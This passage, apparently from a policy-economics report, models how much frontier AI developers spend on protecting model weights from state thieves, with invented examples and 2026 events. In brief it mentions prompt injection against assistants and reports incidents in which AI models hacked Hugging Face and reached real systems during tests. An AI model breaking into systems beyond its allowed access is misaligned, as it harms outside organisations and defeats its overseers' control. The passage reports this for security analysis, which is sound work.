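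States also tend to pay less for each operation. Analysts often judge the difficulty of an attack by the cost of its tools, such as $500,000 to buy or develop a way of exploiting a flaw in the Chrome browser. RAND (2024) points out that state agencies stockpile such tools and reuse them, so an additional operation costs them much less than the full price of the tools. Each use still carries a risk, because a flaw that a victim discovers may become useless elsewhere.

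State attackers can also wait. According to RAND, most intrusions by well-resourced groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Even so, a state has limits. An agency can run only a few top-priority operations, and the specialists it assigns to an AI developer can't also work against a foreign ministry. It may also drop a target if it can get much the same thing more cheaply, for instance by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the developer's model. Like a criminal, a state will stop at some point, but that point depends on national aims the firm can't observe.

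### Where the standard model breaks down

The Gordon–Loeb model holds the likelihood of an attack constant, but against a persistent attacker the chance of a breach also depends on how often the attacker tries. If a firm's security stops 93 percent of attempts, a single attempt has a 7 percent chance of causing a breach, and ten independent attempts have a 52 percent chance of causing at least one.

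A firm targeted by a state also can't count on the attacker moving to an easier target, as the households in the burglar alarm example could. A criminal who wants money can take it from another victim, but a state that wants a particular developer's model will not settle for a bank's customer records. The state may still switch between developers if several have models of about the same ability, and its success then depends on how well the least protected one is defended.

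The assumption of diminishing returns can fail too. RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine groups that range from software flaws to bribery and break-ins. Eight of the 38 are probably beyond criminals but within reach of states. RAND warns that extra protection against one group of methods does not make up for a gap in another. If a developer guards its main servers perfectly but leaves a second copy of the weights on a less secure system, a thief can take that copy.

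The next table shows how this affects the value of each protection. In this invented example, a thief has three independent ways in, and the firm can close each one completely for the same price.

| Ways in that remain open | Chance of theft if each works half the time | Chance of theft if each works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 75% | 99% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

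Each closure reduces risk by more than the one before, whereas Gordon and Loeb assumed the opposite. Against the more capable thief in the last column, the first two closures together remove only 10 percentage points of risk, and the third removes 90. A firm that judged the programme by the results of the first closure would abandon it.

### When the attacker chooses how hard to try

*Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) adds an attacker to the Gordon–Loeb model. The firm first commits to a level of security spending. The attacker then observes the result and decides how many attempts to make. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. It is also a max-min problem, because the firm minimises its costs knowing that the attacker will maximise its gain.

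Each attempt costs the attacker c and succeeds with probability s. A breach is worth G to the attacker, who chooses the number of attempts, y, to maximise

G[1 − (1 − s)^y] − cy

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. The attacker makes no attempts at all if

s ≤ 1 − e^(−c/G)

When an attempt costs little compared with the prize, this threshold is roughly c/G. Ebel and Mitra use the term "price of deterrence" for the spending that brings s down to the threshold.

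The asset in the earlier example has a possible loss of $100 million and a vulnerability of 50 percent. Under the second family of breach functions, with α = 0.1 per million dollars, each $10 million spent on security halves the chance that an attempt succeeds. Optimal spending in the original model is $17.9 million, which leaves a 14 percent chance of a breach from a single attempt. But if the attacker can try repeatedly, at $1 million an attempt for a prize of $20 million, it will make about seven attempts, and the chance of a breach will be 68 percent. The firm does better to spend the $33.6 million needed to deter the attacker, which is nearly twice the original model's ceiling of 37 percent of the expected loss.

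| Attacker's prize | Success rate at which it gives up | Price of deterrence | Firm's best budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 4.9% | $33.6 million | $33.6 million |
| $200 million | 0.5% | $66.5 million | $66.5 million |
| $2 billion | 0.05% | $99.7 million | $99.7 million |
| $4 billion | 0.025% | $109.7 million | $0 |

Deterrence costs about $10 million more each time the prize doubles or the attacker's costs halve. The firm pays for it until it costs about as much as the breach itself, and then the firm's best budget drops from nearly $100 million to zero. If a breach would also cost outsiders $300 million, spending $109.7 million on deterrence would still be worthwhile for the firm and outsiders together, so the firm would spend $109.7 million less than the social optimum.

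The budget jumps because returns to spending increase in this example. The first $17.9 million lowers the chance of a breach from 93 to 68 percent, and the next $16 million lowers it to zero. A partial defence mostly makes the attacker try more often. With other breach functions, the best choice can be an intermediate amount, so Ebel and Mitra sort the firm's decisions into "all in", "some" and "none".

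In their illustrations, the best budget jumps as vulnerability rises. In one, a breach costs the firm $100,000 and earns the attacker the same, and each attempt costs $10,000. By their formulas, the best budget climbs to about $94,000 at a vulnerability just under 80 percent, then falls to zero. Under the original model, the best budget at that vulnerability is about $26,000.

The number of attacks is a poor measure of whether spending is working. In another of their illustrations, the attacker makes about two attempts if the firm spends nothing, nearly four if it spends a third of what deterrence costs, and none if it spends the full amount.

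These figures are all illustrative. The model assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, but a state may learn from its failures, and a failed attempt may alert the firm. It also assumes that the firm knows the attacker's prize and costs. In the table above, a firm that can't tell whether its secrets are worth $2 billion or $4 billion to a state doesn't know whether to spend $99.7 million or nothing.

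### When the defender can repair the damage

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) considers attacks that exploit flaws in a working AI system, such as hiding instructions in a document that an AI assistant reads. The attacker and the defender race to find a flaw. No harm follows if the defender finds it first, but an attacker who does can use it until the defender repairs it.

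The defender chooses a discovery rate, m, and a repair rate, μ. The attacker sees both and decides how much effort to put into searching. Let b be what the attacker gains for each unit of time that it can use the flaw, r the productivity of its search and c the cost of a unit of effort. These combine into θ = br/c, which measures how attractive the system is to attack. The attacker gives up when

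mμ ≥ θ

and otherwise the probability of a compromise is

1 − √(mμ/θ)

In Majumdar and Chavan's numerical example, m and μ both start at 1, θ is 4, and a compromise costs the defender 8 per unit of time. In the next table, the repair rate stays at 1 and the cost of raising the discovery rate varies. The last column applies their formulas to an attacker who values the flaw ten times as highly, as a state might.

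| Cost of one more unit of discovery | Best choice and chance of compromise, θ = 4 | Best choice and chance of compromise, θ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No added investment, 50% | No added investment, 84% |
| 1.5 | Partial investment, 33% | No added investment, 84% |
| 1 | Deterrence, 0% | No added investment, 84% |
| 0.5 | Deterrence, 0% | Partial investment, 80% |
| 0.1 | Deterrence, 0% | Deterrence, 0% |

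Spending does not jump in this model, because each improvement in discovery lowers the risk by less than the one before. But in both models, a firm may sensibly spend less against a stronger attacker. At a cost of 1, the defender spends enough to deter the ordinary attacker but adds nothing against the one with ten times as much to gain. A firm that spends little against a serious threat has therefore not necessarily misjudged its own interests.

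Faster repair helps even when it doesn't prevent attacks. If discovery costs 1.5 per unit and the defender can also buy faster repair at 2 per unit, the best mix of the two leaves the chance of a compromise at one third. But it cuts the average time the attacker can use the system from 0.33 to 0.20.

This benefit depends on the repair ending the harm, as it can when a developer corrects a flaw in a chatbot. The model fits stolen weights poorly because the developer can't retrieve a copy from a foreign laboratory.

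Majumdar and Chavan also study how long a defender needs to find every flaw. If a system has 1,000 flaws and each round of testing has at least a 1 percent chance of finding any given one, their formula shows that about 1,150 rounds, or more than three years of daily tests, are enough to be 99 percent confident of having found them all. The formula assumes that every repair works and that later updates don't undo it. If the developer keeps adding features, testing may eventually find each flaw but always leave another one open, which helps an attacker who is willing to wait.

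The paper describes its numbers as illustrative rather than calibrated. Its simulations agree with its formulas, but this only confirms the mathematics, since both use the same assumptions about how attackers behave.

### When security comes only as a whole programme

Protection against the most capable states may come only in large, indivisible amounts. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires developers to use secure chips and to keep the systems that use the weights in isolated areas, each within a single building. A developer can't add these measures at short notice or buy only part of them. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy research group IAPS, adds that building security into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option.

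A secure facility may also be harder to use. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for running trained models at SL5, a security level RAND had judged out of reach in 2024. The design uses one-way data links, and operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can buy a $2 billion security programme that lowers the chance of a state stealing its model weights from 90 to 75 percent. Buying only half the programme would achieve almost nothing, because the state could still get in other ways. A theft would cost the developer $10 billion and outsiders another $30 billion.

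| | Developer alone | Developer and outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the programme | $9.0 billion | $36.0 billion |
| Expected loss with the programme | $7.5 billion | $30.0 billion |
| Loss prevented | $1.5 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Cost of the programme | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Net gain | −$0.5 billion | $4.0 billion |

The developer declines the programme, although its total benefit to the developer and everyone else is three times its cost. In the earlier example, which had smooth returns and a similar ratio of external to private loss, the firm spent nearly half the socially optimal amount. Here the developer spends nothing on the programme, so the shortfall is the full $2 billion.

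Small changes in the developer's incentives may then have no effect. If a court made the developer pay $3 billion of outsiders' losses, the programme would save it $1.95 billion, which is less than the programme's price, so it would still decline. If it had to pay $4 billion, the programme would save it $2.1 billion and it would buy the whole programme. The modest improvements that followed California's notification law are therefore a poor guide to how a developer would respond to a similar penalty.

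The result also depends on how much the programme reduces the chance of theft. If the reduction were more than 20 percentage points, the developer would buy the programme out of self-interest. If it were less than 5 points, the programme would not be worth $2 billion even counting the benefits to everyone else. The developer turns down a programme that is worth its cost to society only when the reduction is between those two figures. The specialists RAND interviewed disagreed too much about defences against top-level operations to show how large a reduction a real programme would achieve. How much the developer itself would lose from a theft is also disputed.

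*AI Security Priorities* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that each added layer of protection costs much more than the last, while the benefits spread across society. A developer facing only rising costs would still buy the cheaper layers, and would forgo the whole programme only if those layers did little without the expensive ones.

### How AI changes the costs of attack and defence

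AI systems can now do some of the work of both attackers and defenders. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a committee of the US Congress that AI agents can find previously unknown software flaws on their own. Attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used such agents at several stages of their operations, from studying a target to stealing its data. Meserole expects automation to make it worthwhile to attack poorly defended organisations that previously did not justify a skilled attacker's time.

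If so, the argument that most possible attacks never happen weakens. The effect on state attacks against AI developers is less clear. States were already willing to spend heavily on such targets, but automation could let them run more of the operations that now depend on a few specialists.

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do, write and test repairs, and pick out the serious warnings among thousands of alerts. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose members, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, sell the kind of AI he recommends to defenders. The testimony gives no figures for how much AI has changed the cost of attack or defence.

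Even with such figures, the outcome would depend on how spending reduces risk. Suppose AI makes each attempt ten times cheaper for the attacker with the $20 million prize and makes each dollar of defence twice as productive. With the breach function used in the example above, the two changes almost cancel out, and the spending needed to deter the attacker stays at about $33 million. With the first family of breach functions (α = 1 per million dollars and β = 1), the spending needed rises from $9.3 million to nearly $50 million.

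## Whether valuable model weights give AI developers reason enough to protect them

The developer in the last example turned down a $2 billion security programme because a theft of its weights would have cost it only $10 billion. The $10 billion figure was invented, and the real one could be much larger. Anthropic is worth more than $1 trillion, and its business is selling access to its Claude models. If a theft would destroy much of that value, the company has reason to buy strong protection even if it ignores what outsiders would lose.

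### How much a developer has to protect

In November 2026 Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The other figures in the table come from Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

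| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's value at the offer price | $1.5 trillion, or $1.1 trillion without stock options and similar securities | A market price, which rose 17 percent on the first day |
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | The company's own accounts |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of October 2026 | $81 billion | The company's filing; recent sales scaled up to a year |
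| OpenAI's annualised revenue, October 2026 | $50 billion | One unnamed source; OpenAI declined to comment |
| OpenAI's target valuation | $1.25 trillion | Press reports about a funding round |
| Cost of training a frontier model | "Many millions of dollars" | Anthropic's prospectus |

Anthropic's figures are more reliable, because a company can face legal action for false statements in its prospectus, the document that describes it to investors. Annualised revenue can still be misleading, however. Anthropic's actual revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. The training cost is too vague to be much use. The company spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, but that presumably includes the cost of serving customers.

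The argument that self-interest is enough to make developers protect their model weights starts with how small the files are. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, estimates that a model with a trillion weights would occupy a few terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. If losing those files meant losing Anthropic's entire $1.5 trillion value, reducing the chance of theft by one percentage point would be worth $15 billion to its shareholders.

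Anthropic could also afford to protect its model weights. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the registration document the company filed before selling shares.

Protecting weights may also be easier than protecting most secrets. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, points out that hardly anyone who uses a model needs direct access to its weights, even among the developer's own researchers. Most need only its answers, which take up far less space. Suppose a model occupies two terabytes and the only connection out of its secure area carries 100 kilobytes a second. That is enough for about 16,000 words of text a second, but a thief would need more than seven months to send out the weights. A service with millions of customers needs faster connections, so the limit would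 protect it less.

A theft would also help a competitor. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. Stolen weights could close that gap at once.

Anthropic warned investors in an October 2026 filing that states, groups working for them or its own staff could gain access to its models and other intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Spies might get jobs at the company under false names or put pressure on people who already work there. The warning shows that managers know about the risk, but it is weak evidence of how much they expect to lose. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a long list of risks before they sell shares.

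### What a thief would leave behind

A developer still has its model's weights after a thief copies them. After such a theft, Anthropic's customers could go on using Claude the next day, and the company would keep its staff, contracts and computers. By the end of September 2026 it had 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 a year. It had also committed to spending $900.9 billion on infrastructure, by EconoTimes' count. A competitor with the weights would still need enough computing power to run the model for customers.

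A thief would also have to persuade the developer's customers to switch. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, estimates that half of a company's lead on standard tests disappears within six to 12 months. But Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is so deeply built into customers' systems that they would find it hard to replace. If PitchBook is right, much of Anthropic's value lies in customer relationships that a thief can't copy.

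The stolen model would also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, and announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Most of the $1.5 trillion must reflect profits investors expect from models that don't exist yet.

A foreign thief may not compete with the developer for customers. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) describes a warning in Anthropic's filing that new American rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China. If they did, a Chinese company that sold a stolen copy of Anthropic's model in China would take no sales from Anthropic. A military that kept a stolen copy for its own use would not take any sales either. In its position on open-weight models, Anthropic wrote that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to China's armed forces. Those forces could also obtain a stolen model, and almost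 all of the harm would fall on people outside the company it was stolen from.

The owner could lose much more in two ways. The thief could publish the weights, letting anyone with enough computers offer the same model at a lower price, or use the stolen model to build better ones. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company plans to have its models help build their successors, and expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. If that is correct, a theft could help a rival long after the stolen model was obsolete.

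### How rivals copy a model without its weights

Competitors can also get some of a model's abilities through distillation, without breaking into the developer's systems. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models for this purpose since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026).

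American developers restrict access by country, so the Chinese companies go through resellers known as "transfer stations". The companies spread their requests across many providers and switch automatically when one blocks them. To save money, they buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. The data they collect includes the reasoning that the American models write out before answering. The agencies allege that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

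The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, which don't show how much of any model's ability came from distillation. Some details also look wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies themselves say R1 came out early that year. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions.

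If a rival can nearly match a model through distillation, stealing the weights only closes the remaining gap, so the owner loses less from a theft. Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate what distillation can do. He wrote in early 2025 that nobody had conclusively shown that R1 relied on OpenAI's o1 model, and that R1 was weaker than OpenAI's best models on various tests. He expects some attackers will still want the weights themselves.

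Guarding the weights does not stop distillation. To counter it, the agencies advise developers to look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use as much as they can, and to share what they find with other companies. They also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, which would harm customers who were wrongly suspected. Brundage doubts that developers can do much against distillation without making their products less useful.

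Models with published weights put further competitive pressure on the leading developers. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from an American think tank, finds it very uncertain how much of the market will go to cheap models that are "good enough". The more customers choose them, the fewer sales the owner of the best model would have to lose if it were stolen.

### An estimate of the private loss

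The sales that a developer would lose after a theft are worth roughly

R × m × (T/12) × d

where R is its yearly revenue, m is the share of each lost sale that would have been profit, T is the number of months until the stolen model no longer matters, and d is the share of sales that the thief takes. T ends when the owner's newer models have replaced the stolen one or when the thief would have had an equally good model anyway, whichever comes first. Amodei's estimate of the Chinese lag suggests a T of six to 12 months.

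The right value for m is higher than the company's overall profit margin, because a company that loses a customer saves only the cost of serving that customer and still has to pay its researchers. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 was 11 percent, according to Mowshowitz. The table assumes that m is 50 percent and R is $80 billion, which is close to Anthropic's annualised revenue. All the other numbers in the table are invented.

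| What the thief does | T | d | Developer's loss | Share of a $1.5 trillion value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model for a government's own use | 6 months | 0% | $0 | 0% |
| Wins a few customers | 6 months | 5% | $1.0 billion | 0.07% |
| Wins many customers | 12 months | 20% | $8.0 billion | 0.5% |
| Wins many customers and forces a 10 percent price cut on the remaining sales | 12 months | 20% | $14.4 billion | 1.0% |

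Lowering the chance of theft by one percentage point is worth $10 million to the developer in the second row, and would be worth $15 billion if a theft destroyed the whole company. The $2 billion programme in the earlier example lowered the chance by 15 percentage points, so a developer would pay for it only if a theft would cost the developer more than about $13.3 billion, and only the loss in the last row is that large.

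The estimate leaves out lasting damage. If a theft helped a rival stay ahead for years, or convinced customers that the company couldn't keep secrets, it might lower the company's value by 5 percent, or $75 billion. The programme would then be well worth its cost. The case for the programme therefore depends on a theft having effects that outlast the stolen model, even if they don't ruin the company.

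Customers could cause some of that lasting damage by leaving. CNAS expects businesses and governments to care more about security than consumers do. These customers probably worry most about their own data, which a thief who copied only the weights would not have. They might still leave because a company that failed to protect its weights could also fail to protect their data.

People outside the company can react only to thefts they hear about. Brundage notes that a hack could harm users and national security without directly costing the company anything, if the public never found out. A state that wants to keep using a stolen model has good reason to hide the theft. Suppose a known theft would lower the company's value by $75 billion through lost trust, but outsiders have only a one-in-ten chance of learning about it. The expected loss from lost trust is then $7.5 billion, too little on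 its own to justify the security programme.

### Why security costs more than its price

Even a developer with a lot to lose may hold back on security because it slows research. Brundage considers this a greater burden than the spending on staff and equipment. Restricting access to the weights leaves fewer employees able to improve them, and dividing secrets among separate teams leaves fewer people looking at each problem. Employees complain about ordinary measures such as company phones, and they would complain more about a ban on bringing electronic devices to the office. Some traditional methods would be even more damaging. American developers could not require everyone to hold a security clearance, because many of their most important researchers are not citizens.

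Brundage wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a measure that halved the speed of research would be "simply untenable". Most measures slow research far less than that, and companies add them gradually, doing as much as they think they can. He expected this not to be enough to stop the most capable states. His account is an informed judgement about early 2025, and he gives no measurements of how much any precaution slows research.

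Delaying a model's release could cost its developer about as much as a theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model will earn $10 billion a year. Releasing it six weeks late would cost about $1.2 billion, slightly more than the loss from theft in the second row of the table.

Slowing down costs a company more if it does so alone. Suppose two developers could each delay by six weeks to install protection that lowers their expected losses from theft by $1.5 billion. If both delay, the delay costs each of them $1.2 billion, so each comes out $0.3 billion ahead. If only one delays, it also loses $2 billion of business to the other and ends up $1.7 billion worse off. Both therefore go ahead without the protection, as in the prisoner's dilemma that Kunreuther and Heal described for airlines.

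In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also warned that commercial incentives can drive AI companies into a race to the bottom. *AI Security Priorities*, which draws on the views of more than 20 specialists, calls for public investment in security measures that individual companies "cannot justify commercially". Three of its contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells security services to AI developers and could gain from such spending.

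Brundage thinks companies can protect the weights of the most capable models at an acceptable cost, especially if they share tools and research. He would give up on guarding most research ideas, because an employee can remember them and pass them on in a sentence or two.

### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic has since slowed down on its own, at least a little. It disclosed in its October filing that it had delayed training a new frontier model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced what seems to be the same delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company had moved the start of training from November to January, and that he promised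 to wait longer if its security and safety work was not good enough by then.

Mathur reports that Anthropic also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, began to replace outside software with its own, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to security and safety projects and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. The second group is about 2 percent of the roughly 5,300 people it employed in September. Some of that group will work on making models behave reliably rather than on protecting the weights.

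These steps followed incidents in which AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed in its filing that four of its models had reached real computer systems during tests because an outside partner had left their internet access on. None of these incidents involved spies stealing weights, and Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the training delay. The delay is therefore better evidence about the threat of theft than OpenAI's pause, which was a response to a different danger.

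A company that accepts a six-week delay before any known theft appears to take the threat seriously. Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, replies that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one, and that the company's products kept arriving on time. But it accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk.

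Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, which Tech Trenches takes as a sign that investors didn't see the delay as a cost. The rise is poor evidence either way, because the October filing had already mentioned a delay and index funds had to buy the shares that day.

Anthropic's choices may also be weak evidence of what a developer would do for profit alone. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public purpose and the interests of other people it affects, as well as those of its shareholders. Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus that these duties may conflict with financial performance, and a developer without them might not have waited.

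The 18,000 repairs could mean that Anthropic had neglected its systems, or that AI had made flaws much easier to find, so that repairs not worth the effort a year earlier had become worthwhile. Amodei favours the second explanation and says the number is typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry.

Growth in the company's own potential losses may explain much of the timing. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. With that revenue, the theft in the second row of the table would have cost about $58 million instead of $1 billion. A firm considering only its own losses would have had far less reason to buy expensive protection in 2025 than in late 2026, so the Gordon–Loeb model would predict a sharp increase in spending. But secure buildings and chips take years to prepare, and a company that expected to grow so fast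 had reason to start before the revenue arrived. Anthropic held up a training run to finish its defences, which suggests that it began later than its own interest required, unless the threat grew faster than it could reasonably have foreseen.

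## Which causes of underinvestment apply to frontier AI developers

Anthropic may have delayed its training run for its own benefit, so the delay doesn't show that it spends as much on security as society would want. People who argue that developers spend less than the social optimum need four premises:

- A theft of model weights would harm other people more than it harms the developer.
- Developers set their security budgets by what they themselves would lose.
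- More spending would make a state less likely to succeed.
- No contract, liability rule or customer demand makes developers count other people's losses.

The argument could still hold if outsiders lost less than the developer, because any uncompensated loss can leave a gap between the level of spending that is best for the developer and the level that is best for society. The other three premises must hold as stated. For example, if more spending would not hinder a state attacker, nobody has a reason to pay for it.

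### What other people would lose

A theft could give a rival state a military or economic advantage. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes requiring developers to seek approval for frontier models, says that having a model's weights is functionally equivalent to having trained it. In a passage that appears in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), RAND wrote more cautiously that a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost in some, but not all, cases.

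The size of this loss depends on whose welfare counts. If a Chinese manufacturer uses a stolen American model to cut its costs, its American competitors lose sales, but its customers may pay lower prices. The United States loses, but the world as a whole may gain. A military advantage that makes war more likely would harm the world as a whole too, because wars destroy wealth instead of moving it between countries. The socially optimal level of security spending may therefore be higher for the United States than for the world.

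Stolen models could also do harm because nobody would enforce their safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, thieves could remove the safeguards from the most capable models. The thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that restrain developers. The extra harm depends on how far the stolen model is ahead of models whose weights anyone can download, because a criminal gains little from a stolen model if a free one is nearly as good.

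Theft could also make developers less careful. A developer that is nine months ahead of its rivals can spend three of those months on testing. If a rival steals its model, the lead disappears, and every month of testing puts the developer behind. But better security could also intensify the race, because a lead is worth more if nobody can steal it. It is unclear which effect is larger.

These losses are hard to estimate. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) notes that, unlike nuclear energy or electric power, AI has little precedent for security lapses at private companies seriously harming society.

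### How long protection would keep a capability scarce

Even if the losses are large, protecting the weights may only postpone them. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how a capability spreads after a developer first demonstrates it. Better hardware, more efficient methods and the spread of knowledge make the capability cheaper to reproduce, so more and more actors find that its value to them justifies the cost. Export controls and similar tools raise that cost, but they may only delay the spread.

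Sytsma's model is about government controls, but a developer's security has a similar effect because it blocks the cheapest way to get the capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reproducing a capability costs $8 billion today and the cost halves every year.

| Actor | Most it would pay | When it could build the capability itself |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state | $8 billion | Now |
| Smaller state | $1 billion | In 3 years |
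| Large criminal group | $10 million | In nearly 10 years |

In this example, protection delays most states by years but doesn't delay the leading state, whose attacks cost the most to stop. Real states face obstacles other than money, such as shortages of chips and skilled staff, so protection can still delay a leading state. Amodei's estimate of China's lag suggests a delay of six to 12 months.

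Such a delay can still be worth paying for. Developers release new models every few months, so a developer that protects each one can keep its lead even though others soon match any single model.

A short delay also limits the developer's own loss, so the developer still has reason to spend less on security than would be best for society. In the previous section's example, a thief who won 5 percent of the developer's customers for six months cost it $1 billion. The $2 billion security programme in that example is worthwhile for society if a theft would cost the developer and everyone else combined more than $13.3 billion. The next table shows how much outsiders would have to lose for the programme to be worthwhile.

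| How long the stolen model matters | Developer's loss | Outsiders' loss needed | Outsiders' loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $0.5 billion | $12.8 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 6 months | $1.0 billion | $12.3 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 12 months | $2.0 billion | $11.3 billion | $0.9 billion |

The developer would turn the programme down in all three cases. If others can soon rebuild the capability, society may also have less reason to want the programme, but that doesn't give the developer any more reason to buy it.

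The value of the delay also depends on how people use it. Sytsma recommends building defences and controlling the other things needed to turn a capability into harm. For a biological weapon, these might include laboratory equipment and materials. Such inputs may stay scarce after the models become easy to get.

### Whether developers count only their own losses

Mitch and colleagues present two sides of the debate about developers' incentives, one of which holds that developers already have commercial and reputational reasons to protect their models and reduce the risks to society. Leading developers also have the money and expertise to do so without government help, and several have published security commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies on the risks of their most advanced models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling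 Policy* (2026) describes an aim for the benefits of its models to exceed their costs to the world at large. To achieve this aim, a company would have to count external losses.

However, Mitch and colleagues warn that these commitments are not legally binding and that developers may break them when they conflict with commercial interests. Former employees of leading developers have said that their employers were lax about safety and security because they did not want to slow progress. This evidence is limited because the former employees may differ from those who stayed, and few of the people Mitch and colleagues interviewed in early 2025 worked at AI developers at the time.

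Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is more informative because it gives reasons for its security levels. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks. It still recommends protection designed mainly against insiders and non-state attackers, because defenders could adapt after a theft and stronger security would slow innovation. Slower innovation would hurt both Google and its customers, so the recommendation could reflect the company's interest, society's or both.

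OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is also consistent with either view. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent after its models hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI may have wanted to prevent harm to others, or to protect its reputation after a public incident.

### Whether spending can stop a state

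If no affordable defence can stop a state, spending little on defence against states is not underinvestment, however large the loss from a theft would be. *Certified Safe* cites RAND's 2024 work for the view that even large investments may fail against the most capable states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also doubts that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers. The remedy would then be to delay the model rather than spend more on guarding it. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring developers to get regulators' approval before training the most capable models.

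However, RAND's doubts are mostly about top-priority operations. It thought SL4 could probably stop the more common kind, so spending can still lower the risk, though less so for a model valuable enough to become a top priority for attackers.

Anthropic and Google both recommend security at about SL4 for models that can automate AI research, so they probably think that level of security is useful.

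### Whether contracts, customers or the law can close the gap

Some industries have dealt with underinvestment largely by themselves. After widespread card fraud, the payment card industry wrote a common security standard for shops, banks and payment processors, and certifies firms that meet it. Mitch and colleagues report that it did so without the government.

The card industry had an advantage over AI developers because the firms that lost money from fraud already did business with the firms whose security was weak. The people most at risk from the theft of a model's weights may have no contract with its developer. Even under the card standard, some insecure firms received certificates because some of the scanners used to check compliance missed known weaknesses.

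Electricity companies also began with voluntary standards, but some did not fully follow them. After a series of blackouts, the largest in 2003, Congress passed a law in 2005 that let the industry's standards body penalise companies that broke the rules.

It would be hard to hold a developer liable for the theft of its model weights, because the theft might never be discovered and victims would struggle to show that a foreign army or criminal used that particular model against them. Inability to pay damages would limit liability less than it does for most firms. Anthropic's cash reserves could cover a great deal of harm, though not a catastrophe.

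Lawmakers have started to set rules in advance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with a California law on catastrophic AI risks and a European code that calls for adequate cybersecurity. How much such rules reduce underinvestment depends on what counts as adequate security and who checks compliance.

Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to strengthen developers' security.

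| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
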